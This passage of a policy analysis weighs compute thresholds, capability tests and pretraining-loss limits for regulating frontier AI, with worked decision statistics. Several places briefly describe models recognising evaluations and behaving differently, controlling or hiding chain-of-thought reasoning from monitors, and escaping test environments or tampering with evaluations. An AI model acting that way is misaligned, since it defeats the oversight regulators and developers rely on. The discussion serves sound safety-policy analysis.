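A low score may also reflect the evaluator's effort. Synopticon Research, an anonymous website, collected 64 pairs of public leaderboard results in which the same model ran with different agent software, which gives a model tools and manages its steps. The median difference was 15.6 percentage points. In one case, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% with a generic agent and 78% with Claude Code. For comparison, Kimi's hacking score changed by 9.5 points when Moonshot removed cyberattack material. An outsider who tested the two versions of Kimi with different agent software might have missed the effect or found the reverse.

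The Frontier Model Forum recommends that developers match their testing effort to the attackers they are worried about. A novice might use standard tools and copy a known trick for getting around a model's refusals. A well-funded group might train the refusals out of the model. Developers therefore keep versions that rarely refuse, and sometimes give them extra training in the dangerous field before testing them, so that evaluators don't mistake a refusal for a lack of capability.

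Even the results of thorough elicitation go out of date, because users often find better prompts and tools soon after a release. The Forum suggests leaving a margin for this or treating results as valid only for a limited time. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, which can make the results of even careful elicitation misleading.

### Why success and failure carry different weight

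If a model finds and exploits an unknown flaw in a realistic copy of a company's network, it can do that kind of hacking, provided evaluators have checked that the answer wasn't in its training data and that it didn't cheat the scoring. Failures on other tests, however many, don't change that. But the result doesn't establish how likely a real attack is. In a biological simulation, for instance, the organisers provide a laboratory, materials and a clear goal, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

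A model's failure on a test supports a conclusion only under stricter conditions. The test has to be hard enough that a dangerous model and a harmless one would get different scores. But the tasks shouldn't be harder than the dangerous activity itself, because a model that can't design a new pathogen might still help a novice reproduce a known one. Testers also have to elicit the model's abilities at least as well as a capable attacker would.

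The number of attempts also matters. A model that succeeds at a task one time in ten will fail all six of METR's runs about 53% of the time, but an attacker who can make 20 independent attempts with it has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once.

Studies with human participants have a similar problem. Suppose 10% of novices complete a simulated attack without the model and 20% complete it with the model. With 20 people in each group, the expected result is two successes without the model and four with it. Chance could easily produce a difference that small, so the researchers would probably report no clear effect even though the model had doubled the success rate. Larger studies would help, but they are so expensive that the Forum doubts whether developers can run them for every model.

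Despite these limits, capability tests are still the indicator closest to the harm, and the Forum regards threat simulations as the most direct measure of risk widely available. A regulator who distrusts a model's failure on a hacking test won't learn from its FLOP count or loss whether it can hack. Imprecise results can also be useful. An interval of 5 to 66 hours is too wide to enforce a 40-hour threshold, but it shows that Opus 4.6 could handle tasks longer than one hour.

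It therefore makes sense to be quick to put a capability test result ahead of compute when the result is worrying. If the distilled model substantially helped novices in a sound simulation, the European Commission would have good grounds to designate it, whatever its FLOP count.

A reassuring result deserves more caution, but how much depends on the model. A weak model might score far below systems that developers have already tested thoroughly and judged safe, both overall and in the dangerous fields. Better elicitation would be unlikely to close that gap, so a regulator could lift the extra duties with some confidence. A frontier model can't be compared with a stronger, well-understood one, so reassuring results might justify lighter precautions until the next round of training or a fixed retest date, but not a permanent exemption.

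## Could pretraining loss serve as a shared limit?

When a model does badly on a capability test, the evaluators may have failed to bring out its best performance. Pretraining loss largely avoids this problem, because measuring it involves no prompting tricks, tools or refusals. On November 22, 2026, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI proposed using pretraining loss to set a limit that all frontier developers would observe.

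### How to calculate loss and perplexity

A language model gives a probability to every token that could come next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The evaluator shows the model the first three words and looks up the probability it gave to "chocolate". After doing the same for every token in the test text, the evaluator takes minus the natural logarithm of each probability and averages the results:

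loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

Here p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first correct token, and N is the number of tokens. Suppose the model gave three correct tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. They contribute 0.11, 0.69 and 2.30. The loss is the average of these, 1.03, and most of it comes from the token with probability 0.1.

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, or about 2.8 in this example. The model was about as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens. People often use "perplexity" for both quantities, but OpenAI's published figures are losses, since perplexity can't fall below 1. Here are the main figures from Pachocki's essay for OpenAI, converted:

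| Model or level | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Model that began to produce mathematical breakthroughs | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects new abilities | 0.70 to 0.68 | 2.01 to 1.97 | 50% to 51% |

The last column is a geometric mean. The expected range falls around a perplexity of 2, but there is no known reason why that value should be special.

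### Pachocki's case for a limit

Pachocki thinks pretraining creates a model's abilities and later stages draw them out, so he wants to measure pretraining directly. He also points out that loss has stayed useful longer than benchmarks have. Giving GPT-2 a modern test would make little sense, and GPT-4 had largely saturated the tests used for GPT-2 and GPT-3. Meanwhile, researchers have kept reducing loss, and this has kept producing more intelligent models.

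Pachocki's most striking evidence comes from mathematics. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year. When it upgraded to a model with a loss of about 0.76, the model began to solve, one after another, questions that mathematicians on its staff had long thought about. Pachocki thinks the same could happen in pretraining research as soon as 2027. AI would also help with alignment and monitoring, but he doubts that those fields would keep up.

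He expects further transformative abilities at losses of about 0.68 to 0.70. He doesn't know what they will be, and says developers may not be testing for them. He also expects today's methods of checking a model's alignment to work less well at those losses, partly because models will more often recognise that they are being tested.

Developers would therefore agree on a first limit, based on loss and other measurements, and on what they must achieve before anyone passes it. Further limits would follow. Pachocki's example of such an achievement is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he didn't propose a value or date for the first limit.

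The mathematics story is limited evidence because almost everything about the models was improving at the same time. Mowshowitz believes Pachocki's account but questions, for this reason, whether the lower loss caused the breakthroughs. OpenAI would need to apply the same reinforcement learning (RL) to base models with different losses to find out how much the loss mattered.

The argument for tying a loss limit to monitoring is stronger. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on Kaplan's reply to Pachocki, Kaplan accepts that stronger pretrained models can reason more internally without showing it in their chain of thought. He also says that Claude Mythos 5.1 controls the content of its chain of thought on request better than earlier models did. A benchmark score doesn't show how much readable reasoning a model needed to solve a problem. Loss gives some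 indication, because it measures what the model can do without first writing out its reasoning.

### The four challenges Pachocki concedes

Pachocki lists four problems with his own metric:

- Companies test on different text and train on different mixtures of data.
- Loss doesn't correspond to any task that people care about.
- It misses advances outside pretraining, especially chain-of-thought reasoning.
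- Nobody knows the floor, which is the lowest loss any model could reach on text that is partly unpredictable.

The second problem makes it hard to justify any particular number. PYMNTS reports that Google DeepMind researchers have cautioned that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate. It doesn't prove a model is dangerous either. A regulator who chose 0.70 couldn't explain why 0.72 was safe, and Hooker made the same complaint about 10²⁶ FLOP. Pachocki answers that loss is worth watching because it gives warning of abilities nobody has written a test for. That is a reasonable basis for a checkpoint where developers stop and examine the model carefully, but a poor basis for claiming that a specific danger begins at 0.70.

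The floor affects how far apart successive limits should be. If the unpredictable part of the test text sets the floor at 0.60, a model that improves from 0.80 to 0.70 removes half of its avoidable error, and the next model only has to reach 0.65 to halve it again. If the floor is 0.40, the step from 0.80 to 0.70 removes only a quarter. Limits at equal intervals would therefore permit larger and larger proportional cuts in avoidable error as models approached the floor, and nobody can calculate the right spacing without knowing where the floor is. Small measurement errors would also matter more near the floor.

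On November 30, OpenAI adopted the idea as company policy. It called perplexity "our closest approximation of model IQ" and the most promising basis for shared standards when "used alongside other evaluations". It also said the conditions for passing the first threshold should focus on monitorability, meaning how well people can observe what a model is doing and why. Neither Pachocki nor OpenAI has proposed relying on loss alone, so objections to a loss-only limit apply only partly to their plan.

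### How soon would a limit matter?

The urgency of the proposal depends on the steep fall in OpenAI's loss during 2026. Cotra, Denain and Tom Cunningham put the rate since February at about 0.156 a year, against 0.022 before. A model that starts at 0.76 would reach Pachocki's range at very different times under different assumptions:

| Assumed fall in loss per year | Time to reach 0.70 | Time to reach 0.68 |
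|---|---|---|
| 0.022, the trend from 2022 to early 2026 | 2.7 years | 3.6 years |
| About 0.06, the average from GPT-3.5 to the 0.76 model | 1 year | 1.3 years |
| 0.156, the trend since February 2026 | 5 months | 6 months |

Toby Ord's doubt about the shape of the curve matters because it bears on how long developers have to agree on a limit and improve their monitors. They may have years if the bend is an artefact of measurement, but they have months if it is real and continues, and OpenAI's newest models may already have used up some of that time.

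The bend could also be real but temporary. The LessWrong user gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI reportedly struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, then described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If so, the curve was unusually flat before 2026 and unusually steep afterwards, and the average in the middle row may be the best guide. gw doesn't claim to have proved this but considers it the default explanation unless someone offers a better one.

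OpenAI's explanation is similar. Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and less to automation. He adds that AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models, which could keep the rate high after the backlog of human research runs out.

Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training FLOP instead of dates, which would help show why they fell. If the new models fit the old relation between compute and loss, the improvement came mainly from larger training runs and can continue only as fast as OpenAI can add chips. If their losses are well below what that relation predicts, better methods caused much of the improvement, and a compute threshold would give less warning of the next drop in loss.

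### Comparing one company with another

A shared limit needs a number that means the same thing everywhere. Microsoft has made the only direct comparison between companies so far, reporting a loss of 0.819 for MAI-2 Base on OpenAI's text. In a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, places the model in the same range as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol.

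Even this comparison may make Microsoft's model look slightly worse than it is. The text comes from OpenAI's internal code, and OpenAI's models may have been trained on more code written in a similar style.

For companies with different tokenizers, Suleyman suggests reporting bits per byte instead of loss per token. A byte is a unit of stored text, usually one character in English or in code. The conversion is:

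bits per byte = loss per token ÷ (0.693 × average bytes per token)

The factor 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2 and converts the loss into bits. Suppose two companies test their models on the same file. These are invented figures:

| Company | Loss per token | Bytes per token | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 4.0 | 0.289 |
| B | 0.76 | 3.6 | 0.305 |

Company A's model is better per byte. Used as a compressor, it could shrink a million-byte file to about 36,000 bytes, while company B's model would need about 38,000. Company B's model seems better per token only because it cuts the text into shorter tokens, each of which is easier to predict. A limit of 0.78 per token would therefore stop company B's weaker model and allow company A's stronger one.

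Measuring loss in bits per byte gives companies a common unit, but they would still have to agree on which text to use. Pachocki reported losses on code because OpenAI relies on them most to judge its pretraining. He concedes that code would be a poor measure of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of what they were trained on. Code could also be a misleading way to compare a company that trains heavily on it today with one that prefers prose or scientific papers. A fair test would need several kinds of text, and probably a separate result for each.

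Faisal reports that Kaplan therefore compares only the shapes of the curves that Anthropic and OpenAI have published, not their heights. Changing the unit multiplies every loss by the same factor, so the proportions stay the same. But changing the text used to measure loss can alter the shapes, making progress look faster or slower, if a company has improved its models more in one field than in another.

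This problem looks easier to solve than the others. The forecasters Larsen, Lifland and Westover think a reasonable third party could quite easily make a shared dataset for all the frontier companies (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, AI Futures Project, 2026). The third party would have to keep the text out of the companies' training data, because a model trained on it would get a low loss without being more capable.

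### Kaplan's alternatives

Kaplan calls loss "an excellent research tool", but he doesn't think it can serve as a limit by itself, mainly because it doesn't reflect what RL adds. A limit of 0.90 on OpenAI's scale, for example, would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. He also worries that companies could manipulate the number or shift their effort into RL.

He also gives a reason to doubt that better pretraining means more danger. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's automated tests found less misaligned behaviour in models with larger pretrained bases. The misalignment score fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. If the scores are right, a limit on pretraining could hold back the part of development that makes models better behaved. But Kaplan warns that models are also getting better at recognising evaluations, so the scores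 can't show whether the stronger models are better behaved or only behave well because they know they are being tested.

Instead of a single threshold for loss, Kaplan would combine several measures:

- capability benchmarks such as the ECI, applied after RL
- direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring
- tracking of how much AI speeds up AI research
- outside auditors embedded in the company
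- a delay before a developer uses a new frontier model internally to build the next one

The first would have ranked o3 above GPT-4.5. The second addresses Pachocki's main worry more directly than loss does, because it tests whether monitors still work instead of inferring this from the strength of the base model. Kaplan is also somewhat more hopeful about monitoring. He thinks developers can track specific misbehaviour, such as escaping a test environment or tampering with an evaluation, if they strengthen the monitoring models as the monitored models grow.

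The third measure already has a partial basis. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its agents' actions, and how it divides its compute. Anthropic also gives a snapshot of its own figures and plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams.

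Kaplan's list covers more of what matters, but it is harder to turn into a limit. The auditors and the delay are procedures rather than numbers. Developers get benchmark scores and evasion test results only after training the model, when it may already be past the limit. Loss is available earlier, and developers routinely forecast the loss of a large run from a series of small ones, more reliably than anyone can forecast benchmark scores. A company can therefore plan to stay within the limit, and can stop the run if the forecast turns out wrong.

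OpenAI also wants other evaluations alongside loss, so the two companies are closer than the exchange suggests. Their remaining disagreement is about emphasis. OpenAI would build the standard around loss, while Kaplan would rely mainly on tests of the finished model and on people inside the company.

### Would an incomplete limit still help?

Larsen and colleagues assess a simple version of the proposal, in which companies train no models with a lower loss for at least the next few months. They consider it "good, but less good than other pacing proposals".

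Two of Pachocki's four challenges, the distance from practical tasks and the unknown floor, make it hard to decide when a limit should begin. Larsen and colleagues aren't much troubled by these because they think the time to slow down is clearly now, since alignment, security and society's preparations are all inadequate. A regulator who doesn't share that view would have to take both challenges more seriously.

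They are more worried that the limit omits RL. They consider it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for further training to produce a superhuman AI researcher. That system could then probably help build still smarter ones without anyone crossing the loss limit. Pachocki's proposal works best if new abilities depend on better pretraining, and badly if further training can still draw many new abilities out of existing base models. OpenAI's history partly supports the second possibility, since Mowshowitz concludes from its loss curve that nearly all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from work done after pretraining. But much of that progress came from the introduction of reasoning models, which developers can't repeat.

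Larsen and colleagues still favour the limit because they see its incompleteness as a reason to add to it rather than reject it. It would slow one source of progress and give companies a first common standard that they could amend. Companies might treat the limit as sufficient and lose interest in anything stricter, but the three think the benefits would probably outweigh that risk. Their support depends on a reasonable third party deciding whether companies are complying, a condition Pachocki left out. They would be much more enthusiastic if the standard also restrained the build-up of unused training methods, which would otherwise create an overhang.

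A loss limit has at least one clear advantage over a compute limit. A company that finds a way to train the same model with a third of the FLOP gains room under a compute limit, but not under a loss limit. A METR staff member who posts as Tenobrus, quoted by Mowshowitz, calls loss a much better basis for pacing than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

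### When compute and capability tests conflict

Loss may be more useful, at least at first, as a third reading when a model's FLOP count and its test scores point in opposite directions. What matters is how its loss compares with that of well-studied models on the same text:

| Conflict | Loss is better than expected from the test scores | Loss is worse than expected from the test scores |
|---|---|---|
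| High compute, low test scores | The tests or the later training may have left abilities unused | Pretraining probably went wrong, so the low scores are more believable |
| Low compute, high test scores | The base is strong, and more RL could add a lot | RL or long reasoning did much of the work, but the abilities are still real |

Loss helps most in the first row. The weak model from the comparison of laws was trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP but does badly on tests. Its developer wants the European Commission to lift the extra duties, and the Commission has to decide whether the model is weak or was poorly tested. Suppose an older model, thoroughly tested and judged safe, scores 0.300 bits per byte on an agreed text. If the new model scores 0.310, it predicts the text less well than the old one despite its compute, which supports the developer's account. If it scores 0.270, the Commission should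 suspect that the model has abilities that tests haven't yet revealed, and ask for more tests before lifting any duties.

In the second row, the test result stands regardless of the loss. A low loss would still be a reason to retest the small distilled model sooner, since another company could improve the same base model further with RL.

A regulator would have to ask developers for the loss, because no current law requires them to report it and only they have the base model from before RL. It would also have to measure the loss on text relevant to the danger it is concerned about. A specialised biological model may be good at designing proteins even if it predicts ordinary prose and code very badly, so a poor loss on general text shouldn't be treated as evidence that the model is safe.

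## How can conflicting readings be combined into one decision?

Pretraining loss may help explain why a model's FLOP count and test scores disagree, but the regulator still has to decide what to do. It could act if any indicator is worrying, or only if all of them are. It could also combine them in a weighted index, apply them one after another, or leave the decision to experts who weigh all the evidence. Doctors with several tests for one disease face a similar choice, and medical statisticians have worked out how often some of these rules give the wrong answer.

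### Any, all or a majority

Suppose, with invented rates, that each of two indicators misses 20% of dangerous models and gives a false alarm for 10% of safe ones. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so a miss by one doesn't make a miss by the other more likely.

If the regulator acts when either indicator is worrying, it misses a dangerous model only when both indicators miss it, which happens for 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of dangerous models. But it also raises a false alarm whenever either indicator wrongly flags a safe model, which happens for 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19% of safe models. If the regulator acts only when both indicators are worrying, it misses 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 36% of dangerous models but raises false alarms for only 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of safe ones.

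A third indicator allows a majority vote. Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou (2025), in *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, give the formula. With three indicators of the same quality, the share of dangerous models caught is 3 × 0.8² − 2 × 0.8³, or 89.6%. Here are the results for 1,000 models, 100 of them dangerous:

| The regulator acts if | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Models missed | False alarms |
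|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only indicator is worrying | 20% | 10% | 20 | 90 |
| Either of two is worrying | 4% | 19% | 4 | 171 |
| Both of two are worrying | 36% | 1% | 36 | 9 |
| At least two of three are worrying | 10.4% | 2.8% | 10 | 25 |

Switching from "both" to "either" catches 32 more dangerous models and adds 162 false alarms. The switch is worthwhile if a miss does more than about five times as much harm as a false alarm. If only 10 of the 1,000 models were dangerous, the switch would catch about three more and add 178 false alarms, so a miss would have to be about 56 times as harmful to justify it. Requiring agreement therefore makes more sense when dangerous models are rare, and Böttcher and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about rare diseases. For a first filter that imposes only light duties, a miss could easily be 56 times as harmful as a false alarm, so "either" is still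 reasonable.

### Errors that indicators share

The assumption of independence is probably wrong for many pairs of AI indicators. For example, pretraining loss and FLOP counts would both have missed o3, because neither reflects reinforcement learning (RL) well. Böttcher and colleagues note that medical researchers often assume independence too, partly because manufacturers don't usually report how the errors of different tests are related.

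Shared errors add a term to the calculation. The chance that both indicators miss a dangerous model becomes 0.2 × 0.2 + c, where c is the covariance of their misses. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for a disease in French sheep, uses formulas of this kind. If the errors are independent, c is zero. If both indicators always miss the same models, c is 0.16 and the chance is 20%. False alarms work the same way:

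| How far errors overlap | "Any" misses | "Any" false alarms | "All" misses | "All" false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all (independent) | 4% | 19% | 36% | 1% |
| Halfway | 12% | 14.5% | 28% | 5.5% |
| Completely | 20% | 10% | 20% | 10% |

In the last row, the second indicator is useless. In the middle row, it catches 40% of the dangerous models the first one missed, compared with 80% if the errors were independent. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis*, a paper on COVID-19 testing, describes the same effect. When two tests tend to agree, the second is less sensitive among people who tested negative on the first.

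A regulator should look for a second indicator that fails for different reasons than the first, even if it is somewhat less accurate. Two hacking tests by the same team with the same agent software will probably miss many of the same models, so a test by another team with its own tools would add more information.

### One test after another

If the regulator acts only when two indicators are both worrying, it can skip the second test whenever the first is reassuring. In the example, the error rates stay at 36% and 1%, but the regulator runs the second test on 170 models instead of 1,000. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* (Böttcher and Felder, 2025) shows that the order of the tests affects the cost but not the errors. It usually makes sense to start with the cheaper test.

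The first test should also miss very little, since the second can't catch what the first one missed. *Time for a diagnostic sea-change*, an article on tropical diseases, gives the example of HIV testing, where a highly sensitive test comes first and a more specific one confirms the result. Suppose a low FLOP threshold misses only 2% of dangerous models but flags 40% of safe ones, and is followed by a capability test with the original error rates. Together they miss 21.6% of dangerous models, slightly more than the 20% the capability test misses alone, but reduce false alarms from 10% to 4%.

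Other sequences use the second or third test only when it could settle the decision. Under the majority rule, the regulator needs the third reading only when the first two disagree, which happens for 194 of the 1,000 models. Loss could be the third reading when compute and capability tests conflict, although it would help less than the table suggests because it shares some of compute's errors. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* describes another rule, "believe the extreme", in which only people with an unclear first result take the second test. METR's very wide time horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 would be an unclear result.

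*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a plan for pausing large training runs in which compute alone would trigger the pause, because capability tests can't cover dangers nobody has thought of. The tests would only help adjust the compute threshold. When a model reached a given level of performance with less compute than earlier models needed, experts could lower the threshold for everyone. This avoids arguments about individual models, but the first unusually efficient model would get through before the experts had a reason to lower the threshold.

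### Why a weighted index can hide a danger

A weighted index seems like a natural compromise, and Hooker would base thresholds on one. The problem is that a good score can cancel a bad one. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a joint work with the European Commission's research centre, calls this compensability. Suppose a regulator averages four danger scores from 0 to 100, where higher is more dangerous, and acts at 50:

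| Model | Biology | Hacking | Persuasion | Autonomy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 90 | 20 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| All-rounder | 55 | 50 | 50 | 55 | 52.5 |

The regulator would act against the all-rounder and leave the specialist alone. But the specialist's weakness at hacking doesn't make it less useful to someone who wants to make a pathogen.

The handbook suggests a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together and takes a root, for cases where compensation should be weaker. In this example, the specialist's geometric mean is about 32, which makes the model look even less dangerous than before, because a geometric mean gives low scores more influence. The geometric mean would help if the scale measured safety instead. Subtracting each score from 100 gives the specialist safety scores of 10, 80, 80 and 70, with an ordinary average of 60 and a geometric mean of 46.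 If two goals shouldn't offset each other at all, the handbook recommends methods that don't allow compensation. The simplest one here is the "any" rule, which sets a separate threshold for each danger.

The weights are another difficulty. The OECD describes all weights as essentially value judgements, even equal ones, which can hide a lack of knowledge about what matters. Similar indicators also lead to double counting. For example, an index that gives equal weight to training compute, training cost, number of chips and a capability test puts three-quarters of its weight on the size of the training effort. A regulator who uses an index anyway should at least test whether other reasonable weights would change the decision.

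### The point at which to act

Rules based on whether any, all or most readings are worrying treat each reading as either worrying or reassuring, so a score just below a threshold counts the same as one far below it. A regulator can keep more information by using the scores to estimate the probability that the model is dangerous. It then needs to know how high that probability must be before it acts.

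Let p be the probability of danger, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. Acting costs F if the model turns out to be safe, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × F. Not acting costs M if the model is dangerous, so the expected cost is p × M. Acting is cheaper when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to:

p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the regulator should act at any probability above 1/21, or about 4.8%. Böttcher and Felder use an equivalent formula for deciding when to treat a patient.

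M should include only the harm that acting would prevent. If a safeguard would stop only half of the harm, M falls from 20 times F to 10 times F, and the probability needed to justify acting rises to 9.1%. F also depends on the action. An unneeded week of extra testing does much less harm than an unneeded block on a release, so the same probability can justify testing but not blocking.

The formula is less helpful for extreme catastrophes. If a miss is a thousand times as harmful as a false alarm, the regulator should act when the probability of danger is above 0.1%. Nobody can currently tell whether that probability is 0.05% or 0.2% for a frontier model, so the decision would be little more than a guess.

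### A conflict worked through

Suppose, using invented inputs, that a model used a great deal of compute but a capability test found nothing dangerous. Before seeing either reading, the regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous. It also believes high compute triples the odds of danger. The test never gives a false alarm, and missing a dangerous model is 20 times as bad as a false alarm.

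A probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, since one model is dangerous for every nine that are safe. High compute triples the odds to 3 to 9, or 1 to 3, which is a probability of 25%.

All 750 safe models pass the test. If the test misses half of the dangerous ones, 125 of those pass too. A model with a clean result then has a 125 in 875, or 14%, chance of being dangerous. This is well above 4.8%, so the regulator should act despite the clean result. If the test misses only 5% of dangerous models, 12.5 of them pass on average, and the chance falls to 12.5 in 762.5, or 1.6%. This is below 4.8%, so the regulator should not act.

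The clean result is the same in both cases, so the decision depends on how often the test misses dangerous models. With these inputs, the decision changes at a miss rate of 15%. The regulator should therefore ask how often the evaluators would have found a danger in a dangerous model of the same kind. A test that works well on small models may miss more when a very capable model recognises it as a test.

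The starting probability matters too:

| Starting probability | Test misses half | Test misses 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.0%: don't act | 0.3%: don't act |
| 10% | 14%: act | 1.6%: don't act |
| 30% | 39%: act | 6.0%: act |

If the regulator starts at 2%, even the poor test is enough to justify leaving the model alone, but if the regulator starts at 30%, even the good test is not enough to justify that.

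### Who would choose the numbers?

Evaluators could measure part of the test's miss rate. They could train a harmless but comparable skill into a model, hide it, and see how often another team finds it. They could also count the abilities that the original tests of older models missed and users discovered after release. Neither method would give an exact figure, but either would be better than assuming the test finds everything.

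The starting probability and the weight given to compute are harder to estimate because there are few known dangerous models to learn from, so regulators would have to rely on expert opinion. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) argues that AI has no established process for forming a scientific consensus on policy, and that NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, should create one modeled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The panel's authors try to reach agreement through discussion instead of voting. Where they can't, they describe the uncertainty in standard terms tied to likelihood ranges and may set out the competing interpretations.

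Such a panel probably could not honestly give a regulator more than a range. If experts put the test's miss rate between 5% and 50%, the probability in the example lies between 1.6% and 14%, and the regulator knows that the disagreement matters. If every value in the range led to the same decision, the regulator could act without resolving the disagreement. If a conference hosted the panel, industry funding would be a problem. Bommasani acknowledges that NeurIPS depends heavily on it, but he thinks conflict-of-interest rules could manage this.

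F and M are political choices more than scientific ones, because they compare lost profits and delayed benefits with possible deaths. Elected politicians, or an agency answerable to them, should set both values. Developers know best what a delay would cost them, but they have a reason to exaggerate it. Publishing the ratio in advance would help, because a regulator could otherwise look at the readings and choose a ratio that gave the answer it wanted.

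### When to measure again

Another test is worth running only if its result could change the decision. In the worked example with the poor test, the probability that the model is dangerous is 14% and the regulator should act. Suppose it can first run a second test that also misses half of dangerous models, independently of the first. A clean result would lower the probability to 7.7%, which is still above the 4.8% threshold for acting. The regulator would act whatever the result, so it should not pay for the second test.

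A second test that misses only 10% would be different. A clean result would bring the probability down to 1.6%, and the regulator could leave the model alone. To see how much this is worth, compare the expected costs:

- acting at once: 0.857 × F = 0.86F
- testing, then acting only if the test finds something: 0.143 × 0.1 × 20F = 0.29F

Testing saves 0.57F, so it is worthwhile if the combined loss from the test and the delay is less than that. The loss from delay includes any harm the model might do in the meantime, which is likely to be greater if the public can already use it.

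Böttcher and Felder derive the range of probabilities in which a test is worth its cost. If the 10%-miss test costs a tenth as much as a false alarm, the range is about 0.6% to 30%. Outside that range the regulator should skip the test, leaving the model alone if the probability is lower and acting if it is higher. A test is most valuable at the point of action, here 4.8%, where the regulator is least sure which choice is better.

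Running the same test again is usually less useful than these figures suggest. More attempts reduce random error, but they don't help if the evaluators chose the wrong tools or the model recognises the tasks. The regulator needs a different test or a different team to address those problems.

### Missing and refused readings

Sometimes a reading is missing. The OECD handbook distinguishes between data that are missing by chance and data that are missing because of their own value, as when high-income households are less likely to report their income. No statistical test can detect the second kind, and most methods of filling gaps assume that it isn't present.

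Outside evaluators who want non-public information usually work under individual contracts, and Brundage and colleagues report that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of these assessments. A developer that expects a bad result has a reason to refuse the test or keep the result private, so results for AI models could often be missing because they would look bad.

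A missing test should therefore never count as a clean one. If the evaluators in the worked example haven't had time to test the model, its probability of danger stays at 25%, the figure after the compute reading. A developer's refusal to allow the test may raise it. Suppose developers refuse the test for 5% of safe models and 20% of dangerous ones. A refusal is then four times as likely for a dangerous model, so the odds of danger rise from 1:3 to 4:3, a probability of 57%. These rates are invented too, and some refusals have innocent explanations, such as protecting trade secrets. A regulator could offer more secure access before drawing conclusions.

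Weighted indices handle withheld scores especially badly if they simply average the rest. The specialist model's developer would lower the model's average from 40 to about 23 by withholding its biology score of 90.

### What bank regulators found

Bank regulators have combined conflicting indicators for decades and can check those indicators against real bank failures. They can compare a bank's capital, roughly the owners' money that can absorb losses, with its assets in two ways. The leverage ratio counts every asset equally, while the risk-weighted ratio counts risky assets more. The leverage ratio is crude but simple, somewhat like training compute. The risk-weighted ratio, like a capability test, is meant to be closer to the actual danger, but large banks could calculate it with their own models, which might have thousands of parameters.

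*The dog and the frisbee* (Haldane and Madouros, 2012) compared the pre-crisis risk-weighted ratios and leverage ratios of about 100 large banks around the world, 37 of which failed or needed government help in the financial crisis. The risk-weighted ratios of the failed and surviving banks did not differ significantly, but the leverage ratios of the failed banks were significantly lower, by 1.2 percentage points on average.

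For about 8,500 mostly small American banks, the risk-weighted ratio was instead the better predictor. Haldane and Madouros suggest this may be because American banks already had to meet a leverage requirement, which may have encouraged them to hold riskier assets, or because detailed risk measures may work better for simple banks. The evidence therefore shows that a more detailed measure can do worse in the complicated cases it was designed for, but not that the crude measure is always better.

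Their experiment with small samples is more relevant to AI. They tried to predict bank failures with a formula that combined five indicators, including capital, earnings and liquidity. When they fitted it to 100 banks and applied it to others, it did worse than any of the indicators alone, and even worse than assuming the same failure rate for every bank. With 1,000 banks the formula improved, but liquidity alone still did better. AI regulators have far fewer than 100 known dangerous models to learn from, so any weights they fitted to past cases would probably be unreliable.

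Haldane and Madouros recommend putting the two ratios on a more equal footing. If a bank must meet both, falling short on either is enough for the regulator to step in, which is an "any" rule. They also show how much a threshold depends on the errors it is meant to avoid. A leverage requirement of about 4% would have minimised misses and false alarms together in the crisis, but protecting the world's largest banks from failure would have taken more than 7%. The international rule planned at the time was 3%.

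The BSA, which represents British building societies, argued instead in its response to a review of the leverage ratio that the ratio should serve only as a cross-check on risk-weighted capital, supplemented by judgement. Building societies mostly hold home loans, which count as low-risk, so a measure that ignores risk is particularly unfavourable to them. The BSA's position clearly serves its members, but it also has merit, because a crude indicator used as a firm requirement is unfair to anyone whose risk is lower than the indicator suggests. The developer of a weak model with a large FLOP count could make the same complaint.

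### Judgement with a public starting point

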